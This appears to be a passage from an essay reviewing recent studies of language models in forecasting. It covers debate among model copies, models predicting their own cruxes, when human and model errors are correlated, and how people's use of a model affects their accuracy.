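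Access to evidence through search improved the scores of all 12 models. With search, their average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. Without search, their accuracy stayed about the same throughout, although the instructions still told them to consider how they might be wrong.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, also improved a model's score on the same benchmark, from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), by training it with feedback from the outcomes of past events. Nobody can do this with forecasts for 2100 because their outcomes aren't known yet.

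### Copies that debate each other

Another approach is to have several copies of a model argue. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini the same documents about each of 250 prediction-market questions and had them debate before averaging their forecasts. The debate scored 0.182, compared with 0.194 for the best method using a single copy. But 23.2% of the events happened, and a forecaster who gave that number every time would have scored 0.178. (Nobody could have known it in advance.)

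A single round of debate removed about three quarters of the disagreement between the copies, and their errors became almost identical.

Li and colleagues then gave each copy some documents that the others couldn't see at first. The copies exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities. This improved the score to 0.165. Without any discussion the score was 0.170, so most of the gain came from reading different documents.

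Hiding the probabilities may also matter. When all the copies read the same documents but exchanged only arguments, not probabilities, they also scored 0.165. But on a second set of questions, copies with separate documents still did clearly better.

These results fit those from the hiring groups whose members had to pool what they knew. Someone who wants a model to challenge their AI risk forecast may gain more by asking it for evidence they haven't seen than by asking it to dispute the evidence they have.

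### Can a model find its own weak points?

Arguing against a forecast is easier if you know what it depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify what their own forecasts depend on. It defines a crux as a question that a model answers differently across repeated forecasts, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

The main test used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. Each team had three scouting reports, and a model wrote nine forecasts per game, each based on one report about each team. Another step compared every pair of forecasts and listed the factual questions on which they disagreed. Separately, the model read all the reports and predicted what those questions would be.

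Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each list and used a program to group those that amounted to the same question. They calculated the share of groups that contained both a predicted crux and a real one.

To judge whether that share was high or low, they kept the groups but randomly shuffled the labels "predicted" and "real". Suppose a model predicts two questions about free throws, but the real cruxes are two questions about turnovers. Neither group contains both labels, so the overlap is 0%. If you shuffle the four labels, both groups will be mixed two thirds of the time and neither will be mixed the rest of the time, so the average overlap is 67%. An overlap well below the shuffled average means that the predictions are mostly about different things from the real cruxes.

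In the basketball test, the overlap was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would decide the game, while one real disagreement was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

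Vagueness in the predictions, which that example suggests, doesn't seem to explain the low overlap. When Reber and colleagues asked for cruxes as specific as the real ones, the overlap stayed at about 17%, well below the shuffled figure. Taking the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better, with an overlap of 18.8% against 25.1%, but still missed many of them.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Most of the models were small, and the one predicting cruxes for the Metaculus questions had no access to the web pages used in the forecasts. The basketball test is fairer in that respect. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so the ones the model missed may have been mainly unimportant.

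Still, the result is a reason for caution when asking a single person or model where their forecast is weakest. They will describe what they think the forecast depends on, which may not be what changes it. The models were at most marginally better at predicting their own cruxes than other models' cruxes, so having made a forecast hardly helped them predict what would change it.

People may know themselves better than this. But a forecaster who says that their 20% depends on how fast AI progresses might write out the forecast afresh several times and find that the number changes with how much they trust AI companies. They would then have spent their hour arguing about the speed of AI progress when their trust in the companies mattered more.

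### When a model makes the same mistakes as you

A person could instead ask a model to argue against their forecast. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when someone can safely benefit from a model's forecast without knowing exactly how accurate the model is.

If you do know, you can gain from any new information the model provides by giving it the right weight. If you know only that its forecasts have at least some minimum connection with the truth, you might give it too much weight. In Byun and Wilder's basic model, you can be sure of a gain only if:

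*c* < *m* × *n*

Here *c* is the largest covariance (correlation before rescaling) you think possible between your errors and the model's, *m* is the smallest you think possible between the model's forecasts and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in your forecasts that is error.

If your errors and the model's tend to go in opposite directions, *c* is negative and the condition always holds. Otherwise, the condition gets stricter as your forecasts improve. With *m* at 0.5, *c* can be at most 0.2 if your forecasts are 40% error, but only 0.05 if they are 10% error.

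Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.96 for 181 forecasting questions and 0.22 for predicting the results of 43 social science experiments.

The 0.96 correlation is less alarming than it looks. Suppose 40% of a set of events happen, and two people's forecasts vary randomly and independently around 40%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Their errors would have the same correlation, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. There may also be something odd about the study's data, because the people in it had an average Brier score of 0.514, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

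Telling the model to be contrarian reduced the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 on the forecasting questions, and from 0.22 to −0.34 on the social science experiments. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments was the only one in which the correlation became negative.

On the social science experiments, the contrarian model was less accurate than the ordinary one but improved people's predictions more. Combining people's predictions with the ordinary model's reduced their squared error by about 3%, compared with about 6% for the contrarian model's. As with bracketing, errors in the opposite direction from people's made up for the model's lower accuracy. On the forecasting questions, even the contrarian model improved the combined score only from 0.154 to 0.153.

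A model's errors about AI catastrophe could easily resemble a forecaster's, because both learned about the subject from much the same essays and papers. Its objections could therefore leave out considerations that the forecaster also missed.

### Forecasting with a model's help

People who work with models have had mixed results. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six events with a model they could consult. One version used superforecasters' methods and checked its own reasoning for errors. Another was instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. People with either version were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

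The overconfident assistant helped nearly as much as the careful one, so careful reasoning can't account for most of the gain. But one unusual question affected the results a lot. Without it, the improvement was 29% with the overconfident assistant and 41% with the careful one. Six questions are also too few to show that the benefit would extend to other questions. Neither assistant was instructed to disagree with users.

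How people use a model may matter more. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked people in teams of three to forecast events on a prediction market, some with a model and some without. Ming then grouped those who had a model by how they had used it.

| How people worked | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
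| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

The models scored 0.055 by themselves. People who started with a guess and asked the model to check it did worse than people with no model, and worse than if they had always said 50%. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their reasoning instead of challenging it. Someone who shows a model their AI risk forecast and asks what it thinks runs the same risk.

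But each group had only nine people, and Ming didn't assign anyone to either group. Those who wanted their guesses confirmed may have been worse forecasters to begin with.

Another 30 people used a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 9 of the 42 who used an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group of 30 rated their satisfaction with the model at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

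Models can also join group discussions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups with a model as facilitator reached the correct decision, compared with 15 of 46 without one. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) reports that AI agents improved sports fans' forecasts on questions that asked them to choose between two teams. A facilitator can help group members share what they know without taking a side, so these gains may have little to do with arguing the opposing case.

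*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) used a language model as a devil's advocate in groups where some members were junior to others. One junior member said the model made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought the group might as well save its energy if the outcome would be the same either way.
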